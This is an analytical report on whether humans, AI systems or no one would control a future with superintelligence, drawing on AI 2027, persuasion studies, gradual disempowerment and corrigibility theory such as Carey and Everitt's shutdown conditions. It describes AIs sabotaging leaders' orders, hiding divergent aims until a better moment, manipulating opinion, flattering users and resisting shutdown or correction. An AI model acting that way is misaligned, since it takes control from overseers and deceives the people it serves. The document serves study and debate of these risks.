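The Chinese leaders learn that they are not in control around 2030, when they try to suppress pro-democracy protests and their own AI systems sabotage the crackdown. A bloodless coup follows. The leaders had been failing the override test for about two years, but they hadn't noticed because they hadn't yet wanted anything important that DeepCent-2 opposed.

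The slowdown ending never shows the American committee giving Safer-4 an order that Safer-4 thinks is wrong. Readers can infer that it would probably obey, because the scenario stipulates that its training succeeded, but the committee has no such guarantee. The committee has also permanently given up the power to order an end to the treaty's enforcement. Under the treaty, both countries replace their chips with hardware that runs only a new AI, whose duty to enforce the treaty takes precedence over any later order or retraining.

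American voters know even less. When they ask at town halls who controls the AIs, the Vice President refers vaguely to a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but he says Congress would be too slow. He uses the slow executive's problem to justify leaving most of the country out.

The scenario ends without settling who rules the future. The committee could plausibly give up its power to democratic institutions or keep it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2027* as ending in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power", but the slowdown ending leaves open whether the committee will keep its power. They also describe the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives after a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. That approach would give more people a veto and more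 time to find out whether it works.

### When AI shapes what people want

One version of the committee's rule is especially awkward for the override test. *AI 2027* suggests that the committee could keep a superficial democracy by having its AI manipulate public opinion so that voters always want what the committee wants. The votes would be real, and voters might even get something else if they wanted it, but the manipulation would keep them from ever wanting it. People under Tegmark's protector god similarly keep feeling that they are in control.

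The test therefore needs a second part, which asks whether people could have come to want something different. This depends on whether they would have met good arguments against the AI's view, and whether those arguments could have changed their minds. People can be influenced, as students are by teachers, and still be in control. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. If an AI persuades the planning official that flat roofs leak by giving her reasons she can check, her next refusal is still her own decision, but if the AI made up the leaks, the decision is arguably the AI's.

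AI systems are already very good at changing minds in conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, that compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

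Speed explains much of the difference. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. This supports Aguirre's emphasis on speed, but also his critics, because slowing the AI down removed its advantage.

These participants were in a conversation with someone trying to change their mind, whereas in ordinary life people can walk away. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

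| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could be using it.

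This is good news about present chatbots, and it should make people less confident that AI is already quietly changing people's politics. It is weaker evidence about a society run by superintelligence. The covert chatbot had to wait for one policy to come up, but an AI that ran the schools, the news and the ministries would not have to wait. A one-point shift could also reverse a vote of 50.5% to 49.5% if everyone moved in the same direction. An eight-week experiment can't show whether the shift would keep accumulating, but if it did so steadily, it would reach about 6.5 points in a year.

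People may also be poor judges of whether an AI is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and people rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. Whoever writes that instruction therefore has some control over what users come to believe.

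### Scripts, verdicts and regret

Persuasion experiments measure what happens when an AI tries to change people's minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask an AI to make their judgements for them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot site, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic.

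Sharma and colleagues count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to someone doesn't count by itself, and losing a skill counts only if she needs it to form accurate beliefs, make her own value judgements or act on her values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls both the patient's medicines and much of her understanding of her illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses it.

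One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The AI usually did this by agreeing too readily with what people already believed, and less often by inventing things. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

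The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so an AI that called a case "severe" when a human called it "moderate" would count as agreeing. For something this rare, a few such errors could change the rate substantially. The ratings also miss some cases, since people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and they regard both figures as probable lower bounds.

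Some users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them. By the override test, these users were in full control, because they could read each message and choose not to send it, and an unsent message would have had no effect. Yet some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The test misses this because it takes what a person wants as given, and they had skipped working that out. A council that asked an AI what its city should value, and then voted for the answer, could pass the test in the same way.

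Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a weakness in training AI on users' short-term preferences, though it could also mean that many people want to defer to AI.

The planning official's thousand approvals could have a similar origin. If a developer trains the AI on which recommendations she signs, the AI will get better at producing ones she signs. It may learn a lot about good planning that way, or it may mostly learn which phrases reassure her. Either could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

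## What does it mean for no one to be in control?

Suppose the planning AI has learned to reassure the official instead of planning well. She signs whatever it sends her, so she isn't choosing the city's buildings. The AI's developer isn't choosing them either, because nobody there meant to influence what gets built. The AI picks the permits, but it has no aims for the city. If a whole civilisation worked this way, most schemes would have to classify it as controlled by "no one".

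Futures in which no one is in control have very little else in common. They include some where everyone is dead and others where people are all alive and disagree with one another. This difference affects whether people could still do something about their situation.

### Dead, outcompeted, adrift or deadlocked

No one is in control if humanity is extinct and nothing that remains chooses where events go. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war in which rival states program "red lines" into fleets of drones. Each automatic counterattack crosses another line and triggers a larger counterattack, and a country's drones can keep fighting while its people die out. The drones still follow human instructions, so a scheme based on whose goals shape events might class this future under "humans", even though nobody wanted the war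 to go this way and eventually nobody is alive to call it off.

Many AI systems might also compete until they produce a world that none of them chose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for any future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. In one of his examples, digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and the hardest-working ones spread, whether they love their work or fear doing it badly. In an extreme version, which he takes from Bostrom, they lose the ability to have conscious experiences because it doesn't help them compete. Assadi does not count every market or election as a loss of choice, since a society can choose to set up competition for a purpose.

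Institutions can drift even without rivals or an AI with aims of its own. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments whose AI systems keep drawing attention to visible emergencies. Money and staff go to the emergencies, and experts on slower problems leave, until nobody is left who could challenge the AI's recommendations. People still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, but the systems go on applying values written into them decades earlier. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of control becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. These figures follow from the feedback loops built into the model, so they are a poor guide to how long a real government would have.

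Humans and AI systems might instead block each other. For example, parliament might be able to veto any plan for the power grid, while the AIs that run the grid refuse any order they consider unsafe. If parliament rejects new nuclear plants and the AIs refuse to close the coal plants without them, the coal plants keep running although neither side wants them to. Chin and colleagues class a group that cannot "come together" to choose goals with one that has ceased to exist, because neither can set any goals. That describes the group fairly, but the practical difference is large because parliament and the AIs could still reach an agreement. Until they do, each can stop the other's worst ideas. Someone who feared tyrants as much as rogue AIs might prefer this deadlock, at least until an emergency such as an epidemic required a quick decision.

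### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence through drift and competition, even if AI improves only step by step and no AI ever seizes power.

They first explain why societies serve people at all, even if sometimes badly. One reason is that people have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the economy, the state and culture have needed people to keep them going. A company needs workers and customers. A state needs taxpayers, and even dictators depend on soldiers and clerks. A song or a belief survives only if people like it enough to repeat it.

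Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. A translator might first lose clients to a colleague who uses AI, and a few years later both might lose their clients to AI alone. Each person who loses work this way has less influence over how it is done, and so fewer ways to bring their own values to it.

The explicit means of control weaken at the same time. People without wages have less to spend, so companies care less about what they want to buy. They can still vote, but a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from them. They can't threaten to strike if nobody needs their work, and a police force of machines won't take their side.

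When people lose control of one system, their control of the others also weakens. Suppose AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. Lawmakers consult them more often and pass laws that help AI-run media grow. People who use those media for news and entertainment come to see AI management as normal, and object less when the next ministry automates. Anyone who then tries to repair the economy through politics finds that politics has changed too. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible, even if every step was a sensible choice for whoever took it.

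People could grow richer for much of this time. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of its income falls from 100% to 10%. Their income doubles, and their loss of power is only relative. But if AI-run companies bid up the price of land fourfold, people can afford only half as much land as before. Further losses of this kind could become absolute, leaving people unable to meet their needs.

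Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which such a process ends in unintentional extinction. Robots become legal persons, take over nearly all work and outnumber human voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so farms close one after another, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. Machines do kill the people who revolt, but Critch and Tsimerman still class the extinction as unintentional, presumably because hunger and other side effects of the machine economy kill nearly everyone else.

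### AI control or no control?

Kulveit and colleagues define gradual disempowerment by what people lose, so it can happen without any human or AI gaining control. The same is true of loss of control as Chin and colleagues define it. But AIs would make almost all the decisions in a gradually disempowered world, so a reader could reasonably classify it under "AI systems".

The override test helps if we apply it to the AIs. Suppose an AI that runs a food company decides to keep its farmland for growing food for people. Its costs rise, investors leave, and a competitor buys the land and covers it with solar panels. The AI's decision did not change the outcome. If every company's AI is in this position, "no one" is a better answer than "the AIs" to the question of who is in control, even though AIs sign all the contracts.

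The answer changes if the AIs can act together. If they all wanted to keep the farms and could make an agreement that none would break, they could probably keep them. They would then have collective control over farming, as voters do over an election. A scheme's definition of control therefore has to specify whether a group must be able to coordinate, or only be able to succeed if all its members happened to want the same thing. Requiring the ability to coordinate seems better, because otherwise drivers stuck in a traffic jam would count as controlling it.

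On that basis, gradual disempowerment belongs under "no one" for as long as the AIs compete without being able to coordinate, but that might change. The essay *the choice transition* uses its title for a point after which some agent or coalition has enough foresight, coordination and power to decide which forces shape the world, instead of leaving that to competition and accident. Its best guess is that somebody is very likely to reach that point eventually. If AIs reached it after people had lost their influence, people might notice very little difference at the time, but the entry would change from "no one" to "AI systems", even though no AI had ever taken control from a human.

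### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios portray people as far too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes each loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their freedoms often organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

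Expectations could change the outcome too. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of disempowerment might have the opposite effect, because people who believe it may stop it from coming true. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when reactions to AI that hasn't arrived yet become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it.

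Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules. People within each country will differ too. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. He expects that some people who grow up with AI carers will defend AI, while others will resent it for limiting their freedom, and that the two groups may come into open conflict.

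This is a strong objection to treating a smooth decline as the default, but a much weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work only if employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while people still do much of the work, but that is also when they have the least to complain about. Jedlička also allows that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades.

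The economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He expects many AIs, plenty of them owned by humans, to keep one another in check indefinitely. He doesn't see why they would collude against people, since Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to collude even with each other. He argues that any individual today would be helpless if society united against them, but this hardly ever happens to anyone except extreme criminals.

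That is a good reason to doubt a coordinated takeover, but the argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require AIs to collude. The companies that outbid people for farmland compete with each other, and would be just as dangerous to the farmers if they were bitter rivals. Checks and balances among AIs could stop any one of them from ruling the world without making any of them leave land for people.

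Human ownership is the more serious part of Cowen's objection, because the profits of an AI that people own go to people. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, welcomes protections of this kind but points out that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power once factories mattered more. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, though, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they can lose their livelihood. Some critics also question how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and think the same trends would more naturally end with a few people owning nearly everything. If they are right, the outcome belongs under "humans", even if most humans would dislike it.

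### Advisers and collective action

Other critics think that good AI advisers would prevent the problem. If everyone had an AI that understood and faithfully served their interests, it would warn them that they were losing influence and help them respond. On this view, gradual disempowerment is mostly the alignment problem again, and people who solved alignment could handle the rest with AI help.

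The paper replies that even perfectly aligned advisers may not solve collective action problems, in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a country has 100 bakeries. Every owner's adviser correctly warns that if all the bakeries and other businesses replace their staff, hardly anyone will be able to buy bread. But it also correctly advises the owner to replace the staff now, because the other 99 will do so anyway. If all the owners follow this advice, they bring about the outcome their advisers warned about.

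One author illustrates the worry with monkeys whose forest borders a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But other people in the city care only about their own growth and earn more than the representatives, who can't always do business as freely. The city keeps bidding for the forest. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who would start out owning almost everything, while the monkeys never owned the city.

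Advisers could also help the bakers negotiate a binding agreement, and the author is not certain they would fail. He thinks the outcome depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Countries in an arms race might use AI diplomats to reach a settlement that human diplomats would have missed. Or the AI diplomats might race to make threats they can't take back, and weaker countries might refuse a complicated deal because they expect to lose out under it later.

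Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences so good that a community can ignore its competitors. If an unchosen future is inevitable when all three are missing, it is at least as likely as their all being missing. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that coordination then fails as well, and a 50% chance that defences are also too weak if both of the others fail. The chance of an unchosen future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If good advisers halved the chance that coordination fails, the minimum would fall to 7.5%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

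### Was anyone ever in control?

Cowen also asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" If nobody has ever controlled history, it seems superintelligence can't take that control away.

The computer scientist Edward Lee gives one reason to think that nobody has control. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he compares the development of technology to Darwinian evolution rather than top-down design. People supply the mutations by tinkering, the technologies that spread best survive, and the survivors shape the people who keep tinkering. He concludes that we have much less control over the results than we think. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), Lee adds that this will not reassure people who fear losing control of AI.

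Farming is probably the best historical example. According to Assadi, farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

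Nobody has controlled the whole course of history, as the sceptics say, but that doesn't mean people have had no control worth losing. A band of hunter-gatherers that could not stop the spread of farming could still move its camp away from a spring that made the children ill. A city in 1870 could build sewers after a cholera outbreak, even though it could not choose what the world would be like today. In the twentieth century people eradicated smallpox, and governments began removing lead from petrol. People often made these corrections late, but they didn't need a plan for civilisation to make them.

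*The choice transition* supports this middle position. It identifies three barriers to choosing the long-run future: people understand too little of it, care too little about it and coordinate too badly. It calls these barriers "only of degree", since people do understand, care and coordinate to some extent. It also warns that competition between highly optimised AI systems could leave people less room for deliberate choices than they have now.

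Gradual disempowerment threatens the ability to correct particular mistakes. A government that ignored cholera lost workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it had a reason to build sewers even if it did not care about the poor. If it no longer needed those people, it might leave the water contaminated. The table compares three possible standards of control, and its entries are rough judgements made for this report.

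| Standard | When farming spread | Today | After gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody chooses the overall course of history | No | No | No |
| The world is roughly what those who were powerful beforehand would have chosen | No | Mostly not | Probably not |
| People can correct particular large-scale mistakes | Hardly ever | Sometimes, often slowly | Hardly ever |

Only the last standard shows a loss between today and the disempowered world. The second is close to that of Assadi, who compares the actual future with the one the dominant actors would have chosen before competition took over. That suits his question of whether humanity will choose its future, but it is an awkward measure of what most people have lost. The dominant actors of 1750, for example, included kings and slave traders, and few of us would want the future they would have chosen.

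Losing control is also different from ending up in a worse world. The forum post *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* accepts that AI could make the future alienating and bad, but argues that we shouldn't describe the danger as a "loss of control over the future". It separates whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. Hunter-gatherers never had the freedom to choose their future, so they didn't lose it when they got an outcome that most of them would probably have rejected.

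A scheme therefore needs to state its baseline: the date it compares a future with, whose abilities it counts and what those people must be able to do. "Humanity in 2025" is too vague, because a citizen of a democracy could correct many more mistakes in 2025 than a subject of a dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also suggests that delegation shouldn't count as a loss of control while people can still change the objectives, the rules and who has authority.

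One workable baseline would be whether ordinary people could notice a serious harm, agree to end it and succeed within ten years, at least as often as citizens of a typical democracy could in 2025. People in the deadlock over the power grid might do fairly well by this standard, since they and the AIs may agree about most things besides electricity. People in a rich, peaceful country whose institutions had drifted might do much worse, and might not find out until they fell ill from contaminated water.

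## How does an AI that defers differ from an AI that chooses to be kind?

Suppose an AI runs a town's waterworks, and people discover in time that the water is contaminated. They tell the AI to clean the water, and it does. It may have done so because they told it to, or because it doesn't want anyone to fall ill, and nobody drinking the water can tell which. Later the town votes to stop adding fluoride, and the AI expects that stopping will ruin thousands of children's teeth.

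A deferring AI accepts human instruction and correction even when it disagrees. If people told it to stop adding fluoride to their drinking water, it would explain the risk and then stop. A kind AI treats people well because of its own values, but it would not necessarily do what they say. It might keep adding fluoride because it cares about the children's teeth.

The technical literature calls a deferring AI "corrigible". Nate Soares and colleagues gave the usual definition in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the AI repairs it or at least reports the fault. Any AI it builds must also accept correction. A kind AI might do all of this, but only as long as its values favour doing so.

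A deferring AI also has to defer to somebody in particular. At the waterworks, that could be the voters, the mayor or the company that built the AI, and they may disagree about fluoride.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, describes an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts by itself in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range goals. A sovereign need not rule anyone. According to the notes, an AI with an ordinary office job could be a sovereign, and any of us would be one if we were artificial.

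Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is thin, which complicates classing oracles and genies under "humans in control" and sovereigns under "AI in control". A safe genie has to follow the intention behind a command instead of its literal wording, so it must be good at working out what its user wants. If it can predict her next command, it is unclear what she gains by making it wait for that command. A sovereign whose only goal was to do what people would have told a genie to do would behave much like a genie.

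Bostrom also thinks a genie's stop button can fail. The button works if the genie has misunderstood a command and is willing to be corrected. But if carrying out the command has become a goal in itself, the genie will ignore an order to stop. An AI that doesn't defer can therefore obey every command for years if nobody tries to take one back.

*Superintelligence 15* suggests sorting AIs by how far they pursue goals and by how much ongoing say people have in what the AIs do, but it expresses doubt about how much that say would achieve. Suppose the waterworks AI describes each plan and asks for approval. It has to summarise, so it mentions the drawbacks it thinks people might mind. If it has misunderstood what they care about, it will leave out the drawback that would have made them refuse. It might mention the cost and the taste of the water but not that a sacred spring will run dry.

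Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that a genie, an AI that does limited tasks, may be easier to make safe than a sovereign, partly because it can ask its user questions before and during a task. Asking helps only if the AI notices that an instruction is ambiguous.

Bostrom did not conclude that genies are safer overall. A genie, and even an oracle, gives enormous power to whoever controls it. The designers of a sovereign could avoid giving any person or group special influence over it, and could make it resist later attempts to change its aims. That resistance would protect people from a usurper, but it would also prevent them from correcting a mistake in the design.

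### Doing what people ask and wanting what is good for them

The word "alignment" covers both kinds of AI, and one argument on AI safety forums is that this makes people disagree needlessly. Those who expect alignment to be fairly easy usually have in mind an AI that does what a particular person wants. Pessimists usually have in mind an AI that acts on its own, with values good enough to trust with everyone's future. An optimist who points out that AI models already understand instructions quite well can therefore be right, and so can a pessimist who replies that understanding instructions isn't the same as having good values.

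By the same argument, a very capable AI could defer even if it must have goals of its own, because its goal could be to do what someone else wants. Such a mind is hard to imagine because no human is entirely like that, but it doesn't seem contradictory.

An AI that follows instructions doesn't have to be perfect at the start. If it roughly understands what its users mean and wants to do it, they can tell it to stop, ask it to explain itself and correct it. An AI that acts on its own values regardless of what people say has to have the right values before anyone turns it on. The drawback of the instruction-following AI is that it leaves fallible and sometimes selfish people in charge.

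### A chatbot that should sometimes stop

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt express this distinction mathematically for a simple case where a person can ask an AI to shut down. As before, *H* = 0 means that she asks, and *S* = 0 means that the AI shuts down. *U* measures how well things go for her, where 0 is a neutral level, and *U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> is how well they would go if the AI shut down. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and *x* is everything she knows when she decides whether to ask.

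An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. One is obedience, the stronger shutdown condition from the planning example, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, which means the AI would certainly stop if the human asked.

Vigilance means that she asks whenever shutting down looks better than carrying on, given what she knows:

if E[*U* | *x*] < E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> | *x*], then *H* = 0

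The AI has to make sure that she is vigilant, so it can't hide things from her or frighten her out of asking. Caution means that shutting it down would not leave her below the neutral level on average:

E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0

The running example is a chatbot that some users enjoy and others would rather not have. Suppose a user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike a conversation with it. A conversation is worth 1 if she enjoys it and −1 if she doesn't, and having no conversation is worth 0. A respectful chatbot meets all three conditions. It lets her make up her own mind and stops if she asks, so it carries on only when she enjoys the conversation. Its expected value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

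Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI is always beneficial, in the sense that E[*U*] ≥ 0. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant user asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The user therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down is no worse than neutral. Without caution, an AI could obey every request to stop and still be very hard to stop because it had made itself indispensable, for example by running a city's power and medicine.

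They compare this with a "shutdown aligned" AI, which stops whenever stopping would be better for her, whether or not she asks:

if E[*U* | *x*] < E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> | *x*], then P(*S* = 0 | *x*) = 1

A kind AI could meet this condition by working out what is good for her and ignoring what she says. Carey and Everitt give a stranger example, a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. Because the two reversals cancel out, it stops exactly when she would like it to. Its expected value is also ½, so judged by results alone it is as good as the respectful chatbot.

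The difference appears if she changes her mind. An AI is "non-obstructive" if, under each of a given set of changes in what she wants and how she acts, leaving it on would still be at least as good for her as shutting it down, E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>]. Suppose she comes to care only about being able to give the chatbot orders that it follows. The manipulative chatbot then obstructs her, unlike the respectful one, because it still does the opposite of what she asks, which is now worth −1, while shutting it down is worth 0.

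Carey and Everitt prove in general that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves a vigilant person vigilant. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee this non-obstruction. The result gives good reason to treat deferring and kind AIs as different even when they do the same things. The condition resembles the override test, but also requires that the AI not spoil the person's judgement.

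The conditions are very strict, though. People sleep and get bored, so they will struggle to be vigilant with certainty. The conditions also permit some manipulation. The AI could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, as long as the result was good for her overall. And because *U* measures how things go for one person, the theorem guarantees that the AI benefits its user even if she is a tyrant.

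Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a deferring AI can do harm on average and that a beneficial AI can refuse correction. Deference only gives people the chance to prevent harm, and they can fail to take it. This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's guarantee, which requires a vigilant human and a safe way to stop as well as deference.

Some AIs that choose to be kind would still defer, because they were unsure what people wanted. Carey and Everitt show that in certain conditions, including enough uncertainty about a person's values, an AI can be sure of stopping whenever it should only if it lets her make an informed request and follows it. This reason to defer lasts only as long as the uncertainty does. A superintelligence that had studied her for years might think, perhaps wrongly, that it knew her wishes better than she did. AIs that learn people's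 values can ignore instructions if they start from mistaken assumptions about those people, which is when the instructions matter most.

### Can people override it, and does it care?

The independence of deference and benefit suggests asking two questions about a superintelligence instead of one. The table places four scenarios by their answers.

| | The AI cares about people | The AI doesn't care about people |
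|---|---|---|
| People can override it | Loyal minister | Enslaved god |
| People cannot override it | Protector god | Conquerors |

Three of these come from Tegmark. He doesn't say in his summary whether the enslaved god cares about people, but people would have less reason to confine it if it did. The loyal minister was invented for this table because none of his twelve scenarios clearly fits that cell. It is a superintelligence that advises an elected government, warns it of mistakes, and then does what the government decides.

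A "who is in control" column puts the loyal minister and the enslaved god under "humans", and the protector god and the conquerors under "AI systems". It therefore groups the protector god's world, where people are happy, with the conquerors' world, where they are dead, although hardly anyone would rank the two close together. It also separates the loyal minister from the protector god, even though people could live under either for decades without noticing a difference.

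A column that recorded only whether the AI cares would have the opposite fault, grouping the loyal minister with the protector god and the enslaved god with the conquerors. People may need the power to override an uncaring AI in order to survive. If the AI cares about them, that power matters mainly when they disagree with it or when it is mistaken about what is good for them.

The car in Yampolskiy's example, which takes its passenger to the gym for her own good, belongs in the left-hand column. It goes in the top row if she can tell it to drive on and in the bottom row if she can't.

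Asking whether an AI cares about people and whether people can override it leaves out which people. The AI might care only about its owner's family, and the people who can override it might be a cabinet or one man. A caring AI can also treat people badly by misjudging what they need. An AI that doesn't care about them may still look after them very well because a decent government has told it to.

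### Alike until they disagree

If the waterworks AI receives 10,000 instructions over twenty years and thinks each one is sensible, it will carry them all out whether it is deferring or kind. So will an AI that has quite different aims and is waiting for a better moment, as DeepCent-2 does in *AI 2027*. The town could not learn any more about which of the three it has by giving another 10,000 sensible instructions.

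People might notice small differences earlier if they knew what to look for. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) give the example of a person who tells an AI to throw away all the food in the pantry. The AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They count this as a failure to defer, because the AI is pursuing something other than the person's power to correct it. Most people would be pleased about the donation, and would probably not take it as a warning that the same AI, in charge of a country, might divert the defence budget to a charitable cause such as malaria nets.

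A deferring AI doesn't always wait for orders. If a fridge door is open and the food is getting warm, Potham and Harms think the AI should close the door and tell its user that it did, because she can easily warm the food again but can't make spoiled food fresh. A kind AI would also close the door, but simply to save her dinner.

The town could create a disagreement by ordering something the AI thinks foolish, such as repainting the pumps every week. But a kind AI might also comply, since the harm is small and refusing would upset people. As with the planning official's refusals, people are least willing to run the most informative tests, such as poisoning a reservoir to see whether the AI would let them.

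### Who can say no to whom

Jamais Cascio wrote the essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that asks whether citizens can say no to AI and whether AI can say no to people. He named the four resulting futures:

| | AI can refuse illegal or unethical orders | AI does what its operators tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can make choices about AI | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
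| Citizens mostly can't | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

Cascio thinks Careful Choices is the healthiest outcome. In AI as Infrastructure, AIs resemble today's corporations, which are influential but largely subject to human choices, including bad ones. In Angel on the King's Shoulder, leaders use AIs as ethical guides while most people have little say, which Cascio calls a benevolent dictatorship. In 2023, he wrote that And Then It Got Worse was depressingly close to the present.

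In a column showing who has control, "And Then It Got Worse" would be listed under "humans" because AI obeys the people who operate it. But Cascio's table shows that most humans in that scenario have little say.

His other question is about refusing, which is different from both caring and taking control. An AI could refuse illegal orders because it follows the law closely, without caring about anyone. It could also refuse and still defer in the sense that matters most for correcting mistakes. Suppose the police order an AI to find the addresses of peaceful protesters. If it declines and then lets them switch it off, it hasn't taken control from anyone, but it would be taking control if it declined and locked them out of their computers.

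Cascio took the idea from American military training, which teaches service members to recognise and refuse illegal orders. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd normally still submits to arrest and doesn't take command of the army. Cascio doubted that people would build AIs that refuse orders unless there was legal pressure to do so, and thought it might take an awful event that a refusal could have prevented.

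### An AI that agrees it should defer

An AI might also defer because it thinks deferring is right. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. Claude is not a superintelligence, but the document is the clearest published attempt to make one AI both kind and deferential.

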